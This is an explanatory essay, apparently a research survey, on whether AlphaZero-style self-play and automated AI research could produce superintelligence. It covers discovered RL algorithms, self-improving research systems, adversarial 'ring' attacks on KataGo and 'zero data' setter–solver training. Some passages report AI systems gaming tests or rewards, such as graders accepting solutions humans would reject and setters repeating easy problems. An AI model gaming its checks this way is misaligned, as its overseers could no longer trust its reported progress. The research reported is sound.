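An AI system has already designed a learning algorithm that beats the ones people wrote. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, including Silver, had a neural network work out how game-playing agents should learn.

People decided that AlphaZero's network should learn to match the results of its own search. In this experiment, a second network took in each agent's recent outputs and rewards and produced the targets for the agent to match. The researchers trained the second network so that agents using its targets scored higher. Training on 57 Atari games produced a rule that outperformed every earlier one on those games, including MuZero's. The rule also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

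This supports the suspicion that the Bitter Lesson applies to learning algorithms as well as to chess knowledge. But the machine filled in only one important part of the design, and people did the rest. They chose the games, took the score from each game, decided what kinds of output the agents would have and wrote the procedure that trained the second network.

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, writes ordinary computer code. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes, a computer tests them, and the models build on the best versions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a 23% speedup in one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. So a language model helped train its own successor, but the gain was small and a person had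 already decided what to speed up.

More recent systems choose more for themselves. Chan and colleagues describe one, published in *Nature* in March 2026, that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. People had built the sequence of steps it followed, and workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. In April 2026, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did, but people had set the problem.

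These results make it quite plausible that AI will find better learning algorithms when people can define "better". They are weaker evidence that AI can decide which problem is worth solving, the part of the job that OpenAI hopes to automate by 2028.

### Whether better AI research produces general ability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became much more confident about the indirect route in 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to equal the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

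Six months earlier, Reed (2026) cited Patel in *The Goodhart Singularity* to support nearly the opposite view. Patel had written that an intelligence explosion would need AI systems working throughout the economy. Reed agrees and doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the world, would quickly learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and AI companies lack the material for practising most things. Programmers leave their actual work online, but people who negotiate or run companies mostly leave descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't help, because it would still have no data to learn from. Simulations wouldn't help much either, since it may be impossible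 to know what customers or voters want until somebody offers them something.

An isolated AI would therefore have to judge its progress by tests, and might get better at the tests without getting better at the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Reed's example, an automatic grader accepted AI solutions to a set of programming tasks, but human maintainers would have rejected almost half of them.

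The obvious reply is that the AI researchers could invent a system that learns new jobs as quickly as a talented person does, and then have it learn them. Reed doubts that they could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to try it on. The DeepMind experiment suggests he is only partly right. A rule discovered on one set of games worked on others, so a learning algorithm doesn't need to be developed on every problem it will be used for. But the rules were better when they were discovered on a more varied set of games, and the experiment didn't test them on anything other than games.

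Mathematics doesn't settle the disagreement, because Reed would expect AI to do well in a subject where it can practise using a proof checker. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an AI can measure whether a change helped. Patel's argument is therefore a good reason to expect automated AI research, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to match experts in every field by 2030.

Reed's argument is also compatible with the indirect route, in which AI systems would design the training process while hospitals, factories and offices supplied the experience. The AI systems would still do the designing, but the last stage would go only as fast as events in the outside world.

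### Doing the research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, propose building AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. They expect this approach to lead to superintelligence sooner and more safely than trying to remove people from the process.

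Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs in AI usually combined a new method with new data, and researchers hit many dead ends before finding them. Weston and Foerster think AI could shorten that search, especially if companies trained it to collaborate on research as deliberately as they have trained it to write code. They offer no experiment that compares the two approaches, so their claim is more a reasonable hope than a finding. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis is an encouraging example.

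Tadepalli's model suggests that people might not slow things down much, contrary to the usual objection. Suppose a tenth of research tasks still need a person and AI labour for the rest is unlimited. With the value he uses for how well some tasks can make up for others, research capacity could reach about 370 times what the same people could manage without AI. If the tasks can't make up for one another at all, the limit is ten times, because the only gain comes from people putting all their effort into the remaining tenth.

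Progress can therefore be very fast even with people involved, at least while they have something to contribute. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and they expect successful collaboration to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Under their plan, people would help design the first superintelligence but might have little to add to the next.

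## The case that board games are a poor guide

Sceptics disagree about where the comparison with AlphaZero goes wrong. Some doubt that its method works far beyond games. Others expect AI to automate all human work eventually, but later than AI companies hope. A few doubt that it makes sense to forecast general superintelligence at all. The AI results of 2026 have weakened some of these arguments but barely affected others.

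### How much structure people built in

The New York University psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started as a blank slate. He treats what any mind can do as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have almost none of the first three, but AlphaGo Zero had plenty of each. Its programmers supplied the rules, the board layout and the tree search. They also supplied convolutional layers, which let a network that has learned a pattern in one place recognise it anywhere on the board.

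DeepMind's earlier Atari program had much less built in. It received the screen, the score and the joystick moves, but no rules or tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this program on Go and failed, though he had no direct evidence. He predicted that one system for both kinds of game would probably need more built-in machinery than either program had. Tasks further from games would need still more. Language, for example, would need operations on grammatical trees.

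Less than two years later, MuZero provided a test of the first prediction by learning board games and Atari games with one algorithm. It had less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero because it learned the rules it used in its search. But it kept the tree search and added a learned model, so in Marcus's terms it had less innate knowledge (k) but more algorithmic machinery (a).

Marcus also wrote that he would be astonished if a Go program did as well, with similar training, without convolution or something like it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later trained one that used a vision transformer instead. Convolution had saved a lot of computing, since the new program learned more slowly and was weaker for a given amount of search. But convolution wasn't indispensable, because with 32,768 simulations per move the new program played at about the level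 of top humans.

Language models are stronger evidence against Marcus's case. Nobody builds grammatical trees into them, yet they write fluently and have helped to solve famous mathematical problems. But they learn from human text, so their success doesn't show that a system could start with nothing. Marcus is also still right to warn that a small set of built-in parts that is enough for one narrow class of tasks may not be enough for others.

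Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that "games are a very, very unusual thing." Chess and Go have a clear goal and a perfect simulator, and both players can see the whole board.

Hidden information turned out to be the smallest of these obstacles. When the article appeared, no AI could beat the best players of StarCraft II, in which each side sees only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level the following year. According to the article, DeepMind also hoped that its game-playing techniques would help with protein folding. Its program AlphaFold did achieve a breakthrough there, but it learned mainly from protein structures that people had already measured, which fits Domingos's doubt rather well.

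### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, a superhuman program can have serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack it.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights, playing against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

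The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which AlphaGo Zero's designers had also used. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, which used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. At 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware,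 the attacker still won 72%.

Human amateurs can beat this attacker, because it plays ordinary Go badly. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. AlphaZero's design is also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move, the number AlphaZero used in training.

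Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs by training new attackers against each program. KataGo's developer had made the first repair by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The researchers put another version through nine rounds of attack and repair, and also tried the vision transformer.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 simulations per move |
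|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs helped. After nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. The programs also learned to beat the attackers they had trained against, but failed when a new attacker changed the size or shape of the ring, although people handle every version easily. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolution with transformer layers lost far less often to the ring attack, which had beaten a conventional network about 70% of the time. But that test used the original attacker, which is easier to defend against than one that adapts to the new network.

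A program can win nearly all its ordinary games and still be unreliable. Suppose dangerous rings appear in one ordinary game in 10,000, and the program loses whenever one does. Its win rate drops by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so self-play does little to correct the weakness. But an opponent who can produce a ring in 95 games out of 100 will cut its win rate to about 5%.

The transformer's defeat suggests that convolution isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a copy of the program shares its blind spots and never exploits them. This would be a problem for the direct route, because self-play is the part of AlphaZero that many people most want to reuse. A more varied group of opponents, such as the one that trained AlphaStar, might help.

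The contest was also somewhat unfair to KataGo because it couldn't learn from one game to the next. A person who lost a huge ring of stones would watch for the same attack next time. KataGo may therefore still be superhuman at Go, but the experiments show that high average scores are a poor guarantee of reliability. The mathematical proofs of 2026 mostly avoid this problem because a proof checker rejects bad steps even when they are rare, but most work has no such checker.

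### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", proposed by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. A language model learns from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and causality. It may be excellent at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw data.

They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Like Silver's flat-Earth model, it would lack observations, but it would also lack the ideas needed to make sense of them.

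The example is a hard test for the model, since no person got from Newton to Einstein alone either. That took many people more than two centuries, and they could also do experiments. A fairer test would be to give the model the measurements available at some point in history and see whether it could find the next important idea.

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argued that no AI system at the time was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence requires inventing new basic concepts as well as combining old ones.

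AlphaZero is probably the best counterexample to the abstraction barrier. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes work from 2023 in which researchers found superhuman chess concepts inside AlphaZero and developed a way to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it formed these concepts through practice. The abstraction barrier is therefore a better argument against relying on human text than against AlphaZero's way of learning. Genewein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be needed to overcome it. But AlphaZero's designers gave it a board already divided into squares and pieces, so it didn't have to discover those basic concepts itself.

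The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to believe that relying on human concepts limits a system to human level. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns out to contain important new concepts, such a limit will seem even less likely. But mathematics starts with symbols, so even that wouldn't show that an AI can form concepts from a camera's view of a street. Genewein and colleagues add that a large group of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single system could get past the limit. They also expect new concepts about the physical world to need testing, so the speed of experiments would limit progress.

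### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, makes a related objection to language models. He thinks that language is unusually easy to predict, while data from cameras and robots is messier. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

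A system built to predict every detail of a street video would waste most of its capacity on things like leaves moving in the wind. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* explains that AMI's world models are meant to ignore such noise and predict a simpler internal description of the scene. They would learn from video and spatial data, remember past events, and choose actions by predicting the consequences. Unlike MuZero's model, which learns only what helps it play, they could learn a great deal about the world before anyone gave them a goal.

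LeCun and Marcus are both sceptical of language models, but they disagree about the remedy. In a 2017 debate, Marcus listed ten things that might need to be built into an AI, including objects and causality, and LeCun replied that none of them needed to be. Like Silver and Sutton, LeCun wants machines to learn about the world for themselves. If AMI succeeds, it will be a success for the direct route, because people will have designed the new training process.

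In January 2026 LeCun called language models a dead end for superintelligence (Storyboard18, *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about*, 2026). By June he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". The autumn's results suggest he was wrong about "slow" in mathematics. They don't affect his argument about the physical world, because a model can prove a theorem without knowing what will happen when a robot pulls on a cable.

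### Doubts about speed

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is an even chance of full automation by 2040. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose organisation published *AI 2027*, in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

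Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems doing research could keep speeding up their own progress through many tenfold gains with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. The wide ranges around the estimates of r support him, but they don't rule out Kokotajlo's view.

Erdil's forecast is less reassuring than its median alone. If the two events are similar enough to compare, he assigns nearly 10 percentage points of probability a year to the period before 2029 and less than 3 a year from then until 2040. He thinks an explosion is unlikely, but if one happens, it could be soon.

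Erdil also seems to have changed his timeline. An earlier interview that Patel recorded with him and Tamay Besiroglu has a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil now expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the first prediction comes true, it will be much harder to dismiss game-playing AI as narrow. He made his latest forecast after the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so those proofs alone don't refute it.

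### Doubts about superintelligence itself

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the predicted dates and also compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. Genewein and colleagues describe this view as the possibility that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will unfold slowly enough for society to adapt.

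Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is often the slowest step. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could rise far above people. People have always extended their abilities with tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI to help them.

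The Riemann proof makes it harder to believe that AI can't get far ahead of human experts, but Alpöge's work with Claude is also the kind of partnership that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. The proof provides little evidence about adoption. Even Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

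Slow adoption wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A company could in principle train one while most offices were still learning to use much weaker systems. Slow adoption would limit training only if the system needed experience from those offices, as Reed thinks it would.

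## Does learning without human data work outside board games?

AlphaZero never needed a supply of practice problems, because each game against itself was a new problem of about the right difficulty. Researchers have tried to get the same benefit for language models by having them write their own problems. Many of the resulting systems are called "zero data", and most of them improve. But the label usually means only that people supplied no questions or answers after the model was pretrained on human text.

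### Setting and solving problems

The usual method gives a language model two roles. As the setter, it writes a problem, and as the solver, it tries the problem several times. A checker then scores the answers. The setter earns a reward for problems that the solver only sometimes gets right, so the problems should become harder as the solver improves.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built this loop around short computer programs. Suppose the setter writes a program that adds up the squares of a number's digits, and picks 407 as the input. A computer runs the program and records the answer, 65 (16 + 0 + 49). The solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output without running the program. In other rounds, it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from example inputs and outputs.

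If the solver answers 65 in two of eight attempts, training makes those two attempts more likely, much as in DeepSeek's method. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0.75 here, except that it is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. One network plays both roles, so both rewards change the same weights.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no computer to supply the answer. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the setter's reward as

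1 − 2 · |p − ½| − a penalty for repeated questions

where p is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The two rules favour different problems.

| Attempts that match the answer, out of 8 | Setter's reward in Absolute Zero | Setter's reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is empty for R-Zero because at least one attempt always matches the most common answer, but that answer may be wrong. If four of the eight attempts produce 58 and only three produce 65, R-Zero gives the setter the full reward and trains the solver to answer 58.

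Both systems started from Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained. Absolute Zero raised the average score on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Two models with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Models trained by reinforcement learning on existing sets of coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. So the skills carried over to a related subject, though both subjects were already in the pretraining text.

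R-Zero trained models without any answers that people had checked. It raised the average score on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 41.9 to 48.2 for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 49.9 to 53.7 for one with 8 billion. The scores peaked in the second round of training and then fell.

### Problems without a right answer

A majority vote is no use for judging an essay, because no two attempts will be the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the vote with a hint. The setter writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers the question without seeing the hint. The program then calculates how much less likely that answer becomes once the solver does see it:

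δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

If the solver gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ is log(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.22. The setter's reward is δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The solver then learns to prefer answers it writes with the hint over those it writes without it.

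A misleading hint can raise δ as much as a good one, because δ measures only how much the answer changes. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method works, but the proof assumes that the hinted answer is nearly always the better one. They report gains such as 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, and 5.21 on the 2025 AIME. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran G-Zero on two Qwen models and found AIME gains of only 0.8 and 1.9 points. They were testing a rival to their own system, but the difference is still a reason not to read much into a few points on one test.

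J-Zero adds a judge, which scores each answer, to the setter that writes questions and the solver that answers them. A fixed judge can teach the solver only the distinctions it already makes, so J-Zero trains the judge too. This requires pairs of answers in which the better one can be identified without the judge. J-Zero gets some pairs by comparing the solver's answer with the setter's answer to its own question. The solver's should be better because only the solver was trained to answer. It gets other pairs by splitting a question into parts, having the solver answer each part, and comparing the combined answer with one written in a single pass.

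Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 judge the pairs. Claude chose the solver's answer over the setter's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later on. It chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. That figure was above half from the fourth round on and eventually reached 70 to 80%.

J-Zero was still improving in its tenth and last round, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero had peaked in their second. But its judge was a model that other researchers had already trained to recognise good answers. J-Zero raised the smaller Qwen model's scores by 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. A version that never updated the judge still raised them by 7.8 and 6.8, so most of the improvement was possible with only the judge's original training.

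### Games and environments that models write

A question with one answer is not much like a game, where each move changes what happens next. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a whole environment as a computer program, which sets up a situation, calculates the effect of each action and awards the score. The same model then practises in that environment.

SPADE also uses hints, but it measures whether they help. The solver plays each environment with and without a hint, and the setter's reward depends partly on the difference in average score. The hint raised the average from 0 to 1 in one environment and from 0.30 to 0.65 in another. This part of the reward is zero for environments that the solver can't handle even with a hint and for those it has already mastered. The rest of the reward, which has more weight, is for environments that the solver wins about half the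 time.

On eight tests not used in training, SPADE raised the average score by 5.2 points for a model with 4 billion weights, 5.7 for one with 8 billion and 8.1 for one with 30 billion. Training the largest model on a fixed set of 400 human-written environments raised its average by 2.8 points. A fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also raised it by 2.8, and progress faded from about step 175 of 400. This is fairly good evidence that continuing to adapt the environments to the solver helps, although GPT-5.5 also lacked SPADE's memory of earlier environments, which may explain part of the difference.

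In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to AlphaZero by having models invent two-player games in which one side's win is the other's loss. One model writes the rules and another turns them into code, using templates that people built from noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The code that awards the result and hides secret information is fixed, so an invented game cannot change it. A model from a different family then programs the same rules independently, and the system discards the game if the two versions ever give different results. The process produced 26 new games.

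The largest apparent gain came mostly from imitation. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights went from 45.5 to 64.9 on 13 reasoning tests. Li and colleagues first had a model eight times larger play invented games against itself, then trained the small model to copy its reasoning and moves. That step raised the score to 62.5, and the small model's own self-play added the last 2.4 points. Copying the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems was enough to reach 60.8. The games were useful practice, but the small model learned mainly from a larger model that had learned from human text.

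The variety of games mattered more than the amount of play. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the same amount of play, raised the score from 59.1 to 63.5. Adding more records of play stopped helping after about 1,000.

### Why the problems run out

A Go program can't make the game trivial, because the rules fix the legal moves and the goal. Language models that write problems for other models to solve have no such fixed rules, and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that this is why they get stuck. The model writing the problems can earn its reward by finding one kind that the solver gets right half the time and repeating it.

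In R-Zero, a measure of how varied the questions' wording was fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the penalty for repetition had taught the setter to pad its questions to extreme lengths, and long questions contain more different word pairs. Yu and colleagues also found that the questions got harder mainly because they got longer. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related problem, "diversity illusion", in which questions look different but repeat ones from earlier rounds or test the same skill. It addresses this by remembering past questions and comparing the skills they require instead of their wording.

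In SPADE, the setter repeated itself much more when it had no source text to build on. SPADE normally gives it passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. With the passages, 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 different ones. Without them, the figure was 4, and at one point the setter produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

Errors in self-checking cause a different kind of failure. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied the loop with Python programs and with an invented language of 15 operators that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Training collapsed in both, so the collapse wasn't caused by quirks of Python. Surprisingly, training collapsed faster when the setter had access to the true answers but the solver still relied on its own. A plausible reason is that such a setter gets better at finding problems where the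 solver's majority answer is wrong, and the solver then learns from those wrong answers. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), collapse is the normal outcome when the system fails to filter its training data or to tie its rewards to something outside the model.

Even when training is stable, models tend to improve mostly on tasks similar to the ones they practised. SPADE's largest model gained between 6 and 18 points on logic and other puzzles that resemble its training environments, but only about 1 point on the AIME, a maths competition. In GameSmith, training a model to imitate game play added 28.5 points in logical reasoning and 6.7 in tests of knowledge. A superintelligence would also need to know subjects like chemistry, which we shouldn't expect a model to learn from playing noughts and crosses.

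### What a little human data does

Yu and colleagues tried to stop the drift in R-Zero with a small amount of human material. In their version, R-Few, the setter sees up to five human questions before writing each new one. They also add the human questions to the solver's training set. The solver practises on the questions in this mixed set that it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time.

The human questions were a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 from the web. With 5%, the smaller model scored 50.7 and the larger one 56.7, compared with 48.2 and 53.7 for R-Zero. The variety and length of the questions also stayed steady. A model of the larger size trained on the whole collection scored 56.0, so at that size, self-play with about 11,600 human questions worked roughly as well as training on all 232,000. The smaller model scored 3.6 points below a model of its size trained on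 the whole collection.

The help can come from another model instead of directly from people. In *Formal Disco* (2026), a Qwen model writes programs together with proofs that they work, starting from a collection written by Claude. The system rewards variety in four measurable features, such as the length of the longest procedure. Variety rose from round to round, and some later programs were more complex than anything in Claude's collection. Repetition can therefore be avoided, though R-Diverse gives a reason to question whether variety in the four chosen features reflects variety in the skills that matter.

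### When practice adds something to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain how a model can learn from problems it wrote itself. Setting a problem is often much easier than solving it. A setter that can only multiply may multiply 89 by 97 and set the problem of factoring 8,633. By working on it, the solver may learn a method of factoring that the setter never had. This would turn information that was there from the start into a form the model could use.

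They divide the information in training data into two parts:

total = S + H

For a learner with limited size and computing time, S is the length of the best description it can use of the patterns in the data, and H is what still looks random to it. A page of zeros has low H and a series of coin tosses has high H, but both have low S, so there is almost nothing to learn from either. Useful practice needs high S, and what counts as high changes as the learner improves. Absolute Zero's setter sometimes wrote programs that simply return their input, and their S is too low for useful practice.

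Liu, Qi and colleagues think lasting progress requires that the setter and checker improve along with the solver, that the model's size or thinking time grow, and that new information come in from outside. J-Zero's results support the first requirement, and SPADE's documents support the third. AlphaZero needed no new information after the rules of Go, because everything a player needs follows from those rules, including an enormous amount of structure that is easy to check but hard to work out. The same is true of much of mathematics, but not of medicine.

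### Starting from random weights

All these systems inherited their language and general knowledge. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language in which every string of instructions runs, and the learner predicts each program's output one byte at a time.

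They give the generator a high reward when its new output would push the learner's weights strongly in the direction the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. Such a push suggests that the output extends something the learner has been able to learn. They couldn't reward output for being hard to predict, because random noise is the hardest to predict.

The generator had written programs for powers of three by round 256 and for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. The researchers found neither among 164 million programs drawn at random. The learner also became better at predicting English text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had trained on none of them. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or look up a stored item almost perfectly, and it learned to add two numbers.

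This is a remarkable result, and the closest anyone here has come to AlphaZero's starting point. The learner is very small, however, with fewer than 25 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of the Qwen models above. Better prediction of English also doesn't mean that it can write English. Cowsik and colleagues describe the learner's error as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

N is the size of the network. D_u is the amount of experience with patterns found almost everywhere, such as repetition and nesting. D_c is the amount of information about one particular world, such as what words mean or where Paris is. Self-play increases D_u without limit but doesn't increase D_c, so it can't reduce the error below a certain level. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a world have to come from contact with it, and don't propose their method as a replacement for natural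 data.

Human choices helped here too. The researchers tried several rewards before settling on this one, and they picked the training settings that gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. On text and code, practice with artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play.

### How far "zero" goes

The table lists what each system had besides its own practice. The gains were measured on different sets of tests, so they can be compared only between R-Zero and R-Few, and between G-Zero and J-Zero.

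| System | Starting model | Outside help during training | Gain in points | When gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained, 3 to 14 billion weights | A computer that runs the programs | 5.7 to 13.2 | Early, according to Yu and colleagues |
| R-Zero | Pretrained, 4 and 8 billion | None | 6.3 and 3.8 | Second round |
| R-Few, with 5% | Pretrained, 4 and 8 billion | About 11,600 human questions | 8.8 and 6.8 | Later than R-Zero |
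| G-Zero, as Chu and colleagues ran it | Pretrained, 4 and 8 billion | None | 2.5 and 2.4 | Second round |
| J-Zero | Pretrained, 4 and 8 billion | A judge already trained on other data | 9.5 and 7.9 | Still rising in round ten |
| SPADE | Pretrained and trained to follow instructions, 4 to 30 billion | 15,000 documents | 5.2 to 8.1 | Still strong late in a 400-step run |
| GameSmith | Pretrained, 4 billion | Three templates and a larger teacher | 19.4, of which 2.4 from self-play | Imitation levelled off after about 1,000 records of play |
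| Self-Play Pretraining | Random weights, under 25 million | Settings chosen on natural data | Lower prediction error | Gains shrink toward a floor |

The two systems with no outside help stopped improving soonest. The designs differ in too many other ways for this to prove that outside help is necessary, but SPADE's test without documents also suggests that it is. The effect of using much larger models is also unclear, because Absolute Zero and SPADE gained more as the models grew, while R-Zero, R-Few and J-Zero gained less.

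There is decent evidence that a model can learn from human text first and then improve on problems it sets itself. There is much less evidence that a general system could do without human data from the start. One very small network has learned some widely useful patterns without it, but no experiment described here has produced language, science or practical knowledge that way.

None of these models practised in simulated worlds on the scale Silver seems to have in mind for Ineffable Intelligence, so these results don't refute his plan. They do narrow what "starting from nothing" could mean. A system may be able to teach itself to reason about patterns, but it will have to get its facts from the real world, from people, or from a simulator that people have already built those facts into.

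## Can an AI get enough experience of the real world?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which lasted about three days. Silver and colleagues gave it roughly 0.4 seconds for each move. At that speed a game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds, so the program must have played around 1,500 games at a time.

If each attempt were instead a real-world trial that took a week, such as growing a batch of cells or testing a new price in a shop, 4.9 million trials run one after another would take about 94,000 years. Finishing within a year would require about 94,000 sites running in parallel.

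Even then, each site would complete only 52 trials, so the learner could change its approach in response to results about 52 times. AlphaZero's games always used the latest version of the network, which changed continually. And if a result takes ten years to appear, as some effects of diet do, extra sites don't shorten the wait.

The comparison also leaves out most of AlphaGo Zero's practice. The program ran 1,600 simulations before every move, using the exact rules of Go, for a total of about 1.6 trillion over the whole training run.

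Some real experience is plentiful, however. An assistant that helped a million people a week, and learned how each case turned out, would collect 4.9 million results within five weeks. Genewein and colleagues think regular use by millions or billions of people could supply a significant amount of good training data. The shortage is worst where attempts are slow or expensive.

### How much one attempt can teach

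A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a learner succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides, on average,

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Information per attempt, at most | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
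| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | 47,000 |

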